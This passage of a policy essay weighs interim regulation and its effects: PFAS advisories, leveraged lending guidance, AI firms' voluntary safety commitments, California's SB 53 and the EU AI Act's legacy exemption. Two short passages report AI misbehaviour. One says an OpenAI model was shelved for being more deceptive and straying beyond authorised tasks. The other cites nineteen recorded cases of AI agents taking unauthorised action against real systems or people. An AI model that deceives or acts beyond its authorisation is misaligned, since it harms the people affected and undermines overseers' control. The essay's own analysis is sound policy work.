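Chemours, a company that uses GenX chemicals to make polymers, sued over that advisory in July 2022. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed the case in *The Chemours Company FC, LLC v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) without considering whether the advisory was sound. Courts can review an agency's action only if it is final, and a final action must settle someone's rights or obligations or have direct legal consequences. Chemours argued that the advisory had such consequences because EPA could issue emergency orders when water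 exceeded the advisory level, officials could use the level as a target when making a polluter clean up a site, and Utah had written EPA's advisories into its permits for injecting waste underground. The judges replied that the consequences in each example came from a further decision that somebody had to make.

This is logical, but a company that wants a permit in Utah must still meet the advisory's standard. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Chemours Co. v. EPA* summarises the business lobby's argument that the advisory was in substance a rule and needed public consultation. EPA could partly answer this, because the toxicity assessment behind the advisory had gone through peer review and public comment. Companies did get a hearing on the binding limits, when a federal appeals court heard challenges from Chemours, manufacturers and water utilities in September 2026.

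EPA wants to undo part of the 2024 rule. In September 2025 it asked the court to strike down the requirements for four of the six chemicals, and in January 2026 the court refused to do so without a full hearing, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. In May EPA proposed the changes shown in the table. *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (Jones, 2026) found that neither proposal was final on 21 November, so all the 2024 limits were still in force. Utilities have until April 2029 to meet them but do not know which will remain.

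The proposed extension includes an interim protection. According to Morgan Lewis' *EPA Proposes Two New Rulemakings Set to Shape Safe Drinking Water Act* (2026), water systems would have to apply for the extra time, and those with more than 12 parts per trillion of PFOA or PFOS in their water would have to take short-term steps to reduce people's exposure in the meantime. The EU attached no such condition when it gave suppliers of hiring software sixteen more months.

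EPA can abandon guidance far more easily than a binding rule. In September 2026 it withdrew separate guidelines meant to keep PFAS out of drinking water (Weston, 2026, *EPA withdraws environmental guidelines designed to stop PFAS from entering drinking water*). About one in three people in North Carolina, some 3.5 million, drink contaminated water. Being able to drop guidance quickly helps a regulator that is unsure of the evidence, but it also means that a change of government can end protection within days for people who rely on the guidance.

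### Risky corporate loans

Leveraged loans are loans to companies that already have a lot of debt, often to pay for a takeover. In March 2013 three US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), issued guidance on leveraged loans because this lending had grown quickly and its terms had loosened. They warned that debt above six times a company's yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation raised concerns in most industries.

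Bankers doubted that regulators could enforce the leveraged lending guidance, but it still changed how they lent, according to Winston & Strawn's *OCC and FDIC Rescind Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance*. The best evidence on how comes from *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk* (2017), by Sooji Kim, Matthew Plosser and João Santos of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after regulators had published clarifications. Paul Calem, Ricardo Correa and Seung Jung Lee also found that regulated banks' share of risky new loans fell notably after regulators issued answers to common questions in November 2014. The timing suggests that banks responded to what they expected inspectors to do, since the guidance had existed for more than a year by then.

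Some of the lending then moved to firms that the bank regulators did not supervise. The New York economists found no sign that these lenders had laxer standards than banks, but the lenders did borrow more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund the new loans, so part of the risk may have returned to the banks. The guidance achieved its immediate aim of reducing banks' risky lending, but the economists could not tell whether it had made the financial system safer. Their finding is more convincing because the Federal Reserve had helped to write the guidance.

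In October 2017, at a senator's request, the US Government Accountability Office concluded that the lending guidance counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. This law requires agencies to send their rules to Congress, which can then reject them. The regulators had never sent this one. In 2018 they promised that examiners would not criticise a bank for "violating" guidance, but they left the lending guidance in place.

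The OCC and FDIC withdrew their leveraged lending guidance on 5 December 2025, more than twelve years after issuing it. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC rescind old guidance and provide eight lending points* (2025) reports that they called it too restrictive and blamed it for pushing loans towards lenders outside their supervision. The Federal Reserve had not yet withdrawn its own version when Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025) appeared that month. The studies support the regulators' claim that some loans moved, but lending by private funds also grew for other reasons, and the studies do not show how much of that growth the guidance caused.

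AI guidance could likewise push employers towards small, uninspected suppliers of hiring software. An authority that counted only the suppliers following its advice would miss this shift.

### Did companies keep their White House promises?

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangers before release, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, label AI-generated pictures and sound, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

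Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using their original wording. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

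The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though only five months had passed since Apple signed. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged about 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments were closer to what the first group already did. If so, some companies would have earned many of their points without making any commitments.

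Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%. With eleven zeros and no score above two-thirds, the average cannot exceed 21%, so 17% must be the right figure. Secrecy may explain some of the low scores, since companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail. But at least one company publicly answered each question, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

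The best results are less impressive than they look. Companies averaged 92% on labelling, but half of them made no image or sound generators, and most of that half received full marks automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

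Some promises were also too vague to break. Companies promised to protect children, for example, and Meta earned the point for this by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show a company had met them, and that companies publish a progress report, for example after six months.

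### The Seoul commitments and the AI Safety Index

The commitments that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more specific. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, stating what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not do so.

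Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve published safety frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025). The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice from each of the others would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies had set numerical limits on risk or said what capabilities would make them pause. The criteria came from industries with long experience of disasters, so low scores were likely, but the missing thresholds are a serious gap because companies' promises to pause depend on them.

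The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader in scope. Staff at the institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded them in six areas using 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale that runs to 4.3. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on preparing for extreme risks from future systems.

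The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model shows that a company can still slow down after weakening such a pledge, but only at its own discretion.

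The Index has limits as a measure. The experts choose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether one harsh grader moved a score. The panel has gained a member since the previous edition, which could account for small changes in the grades. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement organised by the institute, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A careful company can disagree with that statement.

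A score based on published documents can show that a company has left out something it promised to publish or quietly weakened a pledge, but not whether staff follow the documents. A company could therefore raise its score considerably by writing better documents. The institute admits that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use. None of these studies measured how much harm the codes prevented. That would require comparing injuries, frauds or security breaches involving signatories' products with those involving the products of similar companies that didn't sign, and nobody has collected the data.

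### The model OpenAI held back

In one recent case, a company's own standards delayed a product. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

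This is better evidence than a published framework because OpenAI gave up something valuable. But the delay was short, as GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Outsiders also can't tell how far the first model fell below the standard, or whether OpenAI would have made the same choice if a competitor had been about to release a stronger model. The Future of Life Institute had recommended in July that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to overrule the company's internal safety advisers. The government's access to top models before release may also have made OpenAI more cautious. We can't tell from one cancelled release how often companies release models that should have failed.

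### The EU code and a year without fines

The EU has connected a voluntary code to a binding law. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers of general-purpose models can meet the AI Act duties that began the next month. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and, for the most capable models only, safety and security. Independent experts drafted the code with nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities and campaign groups, so the complaint that rules are made without consultation is weaker here than in the American cases.

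Companies that sign can show that they meet the Act's duties by following the code, while others must show it in some other way. Signatories by August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

The Commission said that during the first year, before it could impose fines, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Companies could therefore fall short without a penalty, but they knew that enforcement would begin in August 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or expanded their safety frameworks as European and American deadlines approached, but that many of these frameworks still lacked measurable thresholds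 and independent audits. The prospect of enforcement seems to have improved the documents, though competition and criticism may also have contributed.

The table sets the companies' promises beside their later grades.

| Company | White House score, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Signed at Seoul | EU code, August 2025 | Index grade, mid-2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
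| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | Signed | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | Signed | C |
| Google | 77% | Yes | Signed | C |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | Refused | D+ |
| Z.ai | Not a signatory | Yes | Not signed | D- |
| Alibaba | Not a signatory | No | Not signed | D- |
| xAI | Not a signatory | Yes | One chapter | F |
| DeepSeek | Not a signatory | No | Not signed | F |
| Mistral | Not a signatory | Yes | Signed | F |

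Whether a company signed a voluntary commitment is a poor guide to its later grade. Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code and came last, while Meta refused the code and came fourth. Z.ai signed in Seoul but had no published framework two years later, and the reviewers attributed most of its grade to regulation in China, where interim measures have bound companies since 2023. The three leading companies did well on both scores, perhaps because they have the staff to write and publish a lot.

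*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and nineteen countries that have no developer of the most capable models. Only 22% of the provisions it found were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these governments legally required a model's developer to evaluate it, so they often have only companies' voluntary tests to rely on.

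### California's duty to disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) falls between voluntary promises and detailed safety rules. Since January 2026, it has applied to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a report that includes their assessment of catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

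The law lets each company decide what its framework contains. This avoids setting technical rules that may soon be out of date, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, because they can now be penalized for breaking their promises. That may help explain why companies have weakened their pledges to pause, although competition would also explain it.

*Trust but Verify*, the November report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, judges the law mainly by the evidence it will produce. Ziosi and colleagues want government bodies to check companies' claims, and say that California still has to settle which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. They call for more capacity to evaluate models and warn that the law does not yet deal with AI that fully automates its own development. Some of the contributors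 have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Californian emergency office, so they know the subject well but are no longer entirely independent.

More than most measures, SB 53 fits the earlier argument for rules that produce evidence, because its main burden on companies is paperwork. But it collects too little of the most useful evidence. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison with the EU's rules, which found that SB 53 doesn't require companies to report near misses and has no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. Catastrophes are rare, so officials who hear only about the worst events will learn slowly. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten test runs, of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people. If every developer regularly reported such cases, officials would see whether the problem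 was growing long before anyone was hurt.

Other states have copied the approach. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Illinois has its own version, SB 315. The same few companies will report to all three states, so three laws will not produce three times as much evidence. The laws would help more if the states agreed on one reporting form that included near misses and each published its figures. California's emergency office must publish a yearly summary of incidents starting in January 2027.

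## Market studies: whether interim measures protect incumbents

California's disclosure law puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers, so a start-up has less paperwork than OpenAI. Many interim measures instead favor incumbents, because they exempt products already on sale or impose costs that a large company hardly notices.

Rules, products and firms can all become entrenched. Switzerland's ban on growing genetically modified crops is an entrenched rule, because Parliament keeps extending it although the safety research ended years ago. A product is entrenched when it keeps an exemption that officials meant to be temporary, as American waste sites did under interim status. A firm is entrenched when it keeps customers or profits that it owes to a temporary measure. A sunset clause ends an entrenched rule, and an end date on the exemption deals with an entrenched product. But ending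 a rule doesn't return the customers a company won while the rule delayed its rivals, so for an entrenched firm, regulators have to lower the cost of entry or use competition law.

### Article 111 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 111, the Act's high-risk duties do not apply to a high-risk system that a supplier lawfully sold before those duties take effect, unless the system's design later changes significantly. For hiring software, the duties take effect on 2 December 2027. The exemption covers "operators", which includes employers as well as suppliers, so an employer with an exempt tool has no duty under the Act to assign a competent person to oversee it. The Act's bans still apply to older systems.

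Under the exemption, as set out in recital 39 of the EU's Digital Omnibus, a supplier that has sold one unit before the cutoff date may go on selling others of the same type and model without new certification, as long as the design stays the same. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's note on the proposal, calls this a significant divergence from the approach for hardware. EU product law normally applies to each unit, so a kettle made after a new safety rule takes effect must meet it, however old the model. By contrast, a hiring tool sold to a new customer in 2031 would be exempt if the same model was first sold before the cutoff date and its design had not changed.

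Most other existing systems have a final date, as the amended article in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows.

| Systems already on the market | Must comply by |
|---|---|
| Generators of synthetic text, images or sound (marking duty) | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models from before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
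| Parts of certain large EU databases | 31 December 2030 |
| All other high-risk systems | No date; only after a significant design change |

Private employers, banks and insurers therefore have the only open-ended exemption. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's two data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS, warned that delaying the start date would let more systems count as "legacy". They also suggested keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency, but lawmakers did not do so. Both bodies had objected to the exemption in 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act.

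### Two identical hiring tools

Suppose two companies build the same hiring tool, and the first launches it in November 2027 and the second in January 2028. The second company must meet all the high-risk duties before it sells anything, while the first doesn't have to meet any of them, even when it sells to new customers in 2029. An applicant rejected by either tool can rely on data protection and discrimination law, but only the second tool comes with the Act's protections.

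As a hypothetical example, suppose the second company spends €600,000 on compliance before launch and €150,000 a year afterwards, and has 300 customers paying €5,000 a year each. Over three years, compliance costs €1.05 million, or about €1,170 per customer per year. The first company can undercut it by almost a quarter with the same product. If the second company had 3,000 customers, the cost would fall to about €117 each, and the disadvantage would nearly disappear. A small latecomer is therefore at a disadvantage both because it entered late and because it has fewer customers over whom to spread the cost.

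The first company loses most of its saving if it also sells to city councils, because it must bring the version intended for them into compliance by August 2030. It could also lose its exemption if it significantly changes the tool. A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the supplier did not plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or the tool's purpose. This definition fits an exempt tool badly because the tool never had a first assessment.

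Because a significant change ends a hiring tool's exemption, a cautious supplier may put off improvements, including ones that would make the tool fairer. But many of these tools run on another company's model, and that company retires old versions every year or two. If authorities treat a new underlying model as a significant change, the exemption will end quickly for those tools. If they don't, a supplier could rebuild most of its product and keep the exemption.

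### The predicted rush to market

Critics expect companies to launch their riskier systems early. Soares quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, who called the provision "a loophole" and said it gave companies an incentive to do so, since those systems carry the most obligations. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory made the same prediction.

In recital 39, lawmakers justify the exemption as a way to give suppliers enough time and to make clear which systems the new rules cover. Another argument for it is that rebuilding an old product usually costs more than designing a new one to the same standard. A company that followed the law when it launched its product can also fairly complain if the rules change afterwards. Without an exemption, employers might also have to switch off tools immediately.

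There are no data yet to test the prediction because the deadline is still a year away, and testing it may be hard even then. Exempt suppliers will probably not appear in the Act's public database of high-risk systems, so researchers would have to count launches themselves. They would also have to compare hiring tools with similar software that the Act does not class as high-risk.

Customers could weaken the incentive. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, interviewed companies and campaign groups in autumn 2025. A maker of medical software described tenders that require products to meet all current and future legal requirements. An exempt tool would satisfy that wording because it meets every legal requirement that applies to it, so buyers who want the Act's protections would have to ask for the high-risk duties by name.

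### Old power plants

American power plants show the effects an open-ended exemption can have over thirty years. Under a programme Congress created in 1977, the owner of a new plant needs a permit that limits emissions and requires pollution controls, while the owner of an older plant needs one only for a "major modification". Engineers then thought plants would last about 30 years. Many of the older plants were nearing that age, and Congress expected each to eventually add controls or close.

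GAO's *Air Emissions and Electricity Generation at U.S. Power Plants* (2012) counted 1,485 generating units from 1978 or earlier still running in 2010, or 43% of all fossil-fuel units. They produced 45% of the electricity from fossil-fuel units and 75% of the sulphur dioxide, emitting 3.6 times as much per megawatt-hour as newer units. The exemption does not explain all of that difference, because 93% of the older units' electricity came from coal, which emits far more sulphur dioxide than gas. Comparing only coal-fired units is fairer, and 26% of the older ones had sulphur dioxide controls, against 63% of the newer ones.

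Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, explains why owners keep old equipment under such rules. In his model, owners scrap a machine once its yearly maintenance costs as much as it earns, and companies buy new machines until the lifetime profit on one only just covers its price. Suppose that maintenance costs 0.5t a year at age t, and ignore interest. A machine that lasts T years then earns 0.5T a year, and its price M must satisfy

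0.25T² = M.

At a price of 100, machines last 20 years and earn 10 a year. If a rule adds 44 to the price of new machines only, machines last 24 years and earn 12 a year, because fewer companies buy new ones and the price of what the machines make goes up. The owners of old machines collect the extra 2 a year without paying for any controls.

Incumbents profit from rules that are stricter for new factories than for existing ones, and Stavins thinks this helps explain why such rules are so common. Established firms and their trade associations want strict standards for newcomers, and environmental groups support the same standards as progress. Legislators like to put the burden on factories that have not been built, since their future owners and workers do not yet vote. Under some conditions, a stricter standard for new equipment can raise total pollution for a time, because old equipment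 stays in use longer. Stavins found that empirical studies confirm the delay in replacement and the higher costs, but only some confirm the slower environmental progress.

The exemption also discouraged investment in old plants, though the evidence is thinner. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, a study of coal-fired plants, found some evidence that owners facing a higher risk of enforcement spent less on their plants. It found no clear effect on how the plants operated.

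Exempting existing software from new rules should cause fewer problems than exempting existing power plants. Stavins expects the worst results where equipment wears out and becomes outdated slowly, and few companies will want a 2027 hiring tool in 2057. But even a five-year exemption would cover millions of job applications.

### Chemicals and medical devices from before 1976

Two American laws passed in 1976 also created exemptions that lasted far longer than planned. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company had to notify EPA before making a new chemical, but roughly 62,000 chemicals already in use could stay on sale without review. EPA could order tests on an existing chemical only after showing that it might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it, which was difficult to show without test data. Over about three decades, EPA required testing for some 200 of the existing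 chemicals and restricted five. In 1991, a federal appeals court threw out most of its ban on asbestos.

Here the exemption helped old products more than old firms, and the people exposed to the chemicals were harmed most. A company with a new chemical had to submit only the data it already had, and most notices contained no health tests, so newcomers also faced a low barrier.

The gap between the rules for old and new chemicals was larger in Europe than in the United States. From 1981 companies had to test a new chemical once they sold more than small quantities, but about 100,000 older ones mostly escaped testing, which gave the industry good reason to keep using them. The EU ended this with its REACH regulation of 2006, which made companies register old chemicals as well. They had until 2010 for those they made in the largest amounts, until 2013 for the next group and until 2018 for the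 rest. Congress reformed the American law in 2016 and gave EPA deadlines for reviewing old chemicals. In 2024 EPA banned the last type of asbestos still in commercial use.

The other 1976 law required makers of the riskiest medical devices, such as some implants, to prove safety and effectiveness in a full review. Until the FDA called for that evidence, device types already on the market could go through a lighter review, in which a company only shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. In 1990 Congress told the agency to finish closing this route to high-risk devices. In January 2009 GAO reported that 20 high-risk types could still use it, and that the FDA had cleared 228 submissions for high-risk devices this way between 2003 and 2007.

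One of those types was the metal-on-metal hip. In 2010 the manufacturer DePuy recalled a hip implant that the FDA had cleared on the lighter route. Surgeons had put it into about 93,000 people worldwide, and too many had needed a second operation. The FDA did not require the full review for such hips until 2016, forty years after the law passed.

The American device exemption entrenched a type of product but did not shut out newcomers, because any company could use the lighter review by copying an old design. Under Article 111, only the supplier that launched in time can keep selling its model without the duties, and a competitor with an identical tool gets no benefit. The American arrangement is therefore better for competition. Both are bad for safety, and a firm end date like those in the EU's chemical law would fix that problem in either.

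### Data protection law and market concentration

An interim measure can favour incumbents even if it exempts no one. A new rule usually brings some fixed costs, such as legal advice, which a large company spreads over more customers. The best-studied case is a permanent law, the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018.

The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 popular websites and recorded which outside companies each used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. A week after the law took effect, websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%.

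Economists usually measure concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

If four firms have equal market shares, the sum of their squared shares is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one grows to 40% and the others shrink to 20% each, the sum is 0.28, an increase of 12%, so a rise of 17% is substantial. Most of the rise came from growth in the relative shares of suppliers owned by Google and Facebook. It occurred mainly among suppliers that handle personal data, which suggests that the law caused it.

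The overall increase had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it persisted among advertising suppliers, whom regulators were watching most closely. Website owners may have feared strict enforcement in the first weeks and relaxed when it didn't come.

Other researchers reached different answers, partly because they measured different things. Christian Peukert and colleagues tracked more than 110,000 websites until six months after the law took effect and found that every large supplier lost business, but Google lost the least, so its share rose. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and concluded that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new apps entering. However, the store serves the whole world, so it is hard to find apps unaffected by the law for comparison. Vincent Lefrere and colleagues compared European and American news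 and media websites and found no significant fall in new content.

These studies suggest that a costly rule can push customers towards well-known suppliers at first, because buyers who are unsure of the law choose a supplier that seems safe. How long this effect lasts probably depends on how long the uncertainty does. That is a problem for an interim measure, which may expire before the early advantage has worn off.

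The interviews by Hacker and colleagues suggest that the same thing has begun with AI. One industrial company said that big providers such as Adobe and Microsoft took their obligations seriously, while smaller vendors fell far short. A start-up founder said they had to hire a regulatory officer from the first day. These firms have an interest in lighter rules, and the German AI Association supported the study. The interviews are therefore evidence of what companies believe, not of changes in market share.

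Some of the testimony counts against delay. The head of research at one small company said that firms that prepared early were at a disadvantage because they had spent heavily while others ignored the law. The EU's postponement made that worse by rewarding companies that had waited. Jürgen Bering, a lawyer at a German civil rights group, preferred weak enforcement to a formal postponement. He argued that authorities would have been lenient and short of staff at first anyway, but could still have pursued deliberate and very serious violations. American regulators call this approach enforcement discretion, and Bering had a good case for using it with hiring tools.

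### The British sandbox

Interim measures can also help newcomers, as Congress intended with conditional registration for pesticides. A more recent example is the regulatory sandbox that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened in 2016. Accepted firms can test a new financial product on a limited number of real customers, under supervision and often with a restricted licence, before they meet every requirement.

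Firms entered the sandbox in successive groups, so Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr, Leonardo Gambacorta and Ouarda Merrouche could compare those already in it with similar firms outside it. After entering, firms raised 15% more capital, and their chance of raising any rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents. The researchers attribute these gains to lower regulatory costs and to investors knowing more about the firms.

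The regulator chose which firms to admit, and it may have picked ones that would have attracted investors anyway. Comparing successive groups reduces that problem but does not remove it. Some of the money may also have been diverted from other start-ups. The study measured funding, so it doesn't show whether customers were safer.

The AI Act has sandboxes too, and a company that follows a sandbox's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act for what it does there. But the Digital Omnibus gave member states until 2 August 2027 to set one up (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). In a country that waits until the deadline, a small supplier of hiring software will have four months in the sandbox before the duties start. Opening the sandboxes earlier would have helped newcomers more than the exemption from fines does.

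### Licensing, pauses and the leading AI laboratories

The argument about incumbents is most heated over the most capable models. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators by spreading fear, and said the resulting state laws were damaging start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that month that California's law exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

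Whether interim measures protect incumbents depends on where the threshold lies. Suppose that testing a model and documenting the results costs $5 million. That adds 2.5% to the budget of a company that spends $200 million on training, and the price of computing power keeps out far more competitors than the rule does. For a company that adapts somebody else's model for $500,000, the same $5 million is ten times the whole budget. A licence that covered both companies would put the second out of business. A licence required only above the computing threshold in California's law would not affect it directly.

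Waiting time may matter more than cost under a law such as the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release. An established laboratory can rely on income from its existing products while officials decide, but a newcomer with a year's money left may not survive a six-month review. A deadline for the decision would help newcomers more than lower fees.

Thresholds based on computing operations become outdated as training methods improve. The same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the limit. Revenue is a worse guide to danger than computing power. The EDPB and EDPS objected to the EU's relief for smaller firms, arguing that AI spreads so easily that a company's size may not determine how much harm its high-risk system can do.

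The European Union kept the relief for smaller companies but mostly limited it to paperwork and penalties. Small companies, and now mid-sized ones with up to about 750 staff, may file simpler technical documents. A large company that breaks the high-risk rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is whichever is lower, so the maximum for one with a turnover of €100 million falls from €15 million to €3 million. Smaller companies still have to check their data for bias. This is a better compromise than a full exemption, because an applicant rejected by a small firm's tool needs the same protection as one rejected by a large firm's.

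A separate worry about pauses, which underlies Karpf's objection to Amodei's proposals, is that they keep the leading company in front. Whether they do depends on what the limit restricts and whom it covers. For example, a follower might be four months behind the leader.

- Under a cap on capability, such as OpenAI's proposed limits, the leader stops at the cap and the follower arrives four months later. The gap closes.
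- If both must work at half speed, the follower needs eight months to reach the leader's present position, so the gap doubles in time.
- If the speed limit covers only the leader, the follower gains half a month's progress every month and draws level after eight months.

A speed limit on every company therefore protects the leader best, and it is close to what Amodei proposes. A cap on capability hurts the leader most, so OpenAI's support for one is more persuasive evidence of real concern, although OpenAI has not said where the first cap should be. The third version would be the hardest to defend on safety grounds, because the follower would soon have a model as dangerous as the leader's with no limit on it.

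Emergency powers do not reliably favour leading companies. The American export-control order of June 2026 hurt Anthropic while its competitors kept selling their models. An official with that much discretion can help or hurt any company, but large companies can better afford lawyers and lobbyists to influence the decision.
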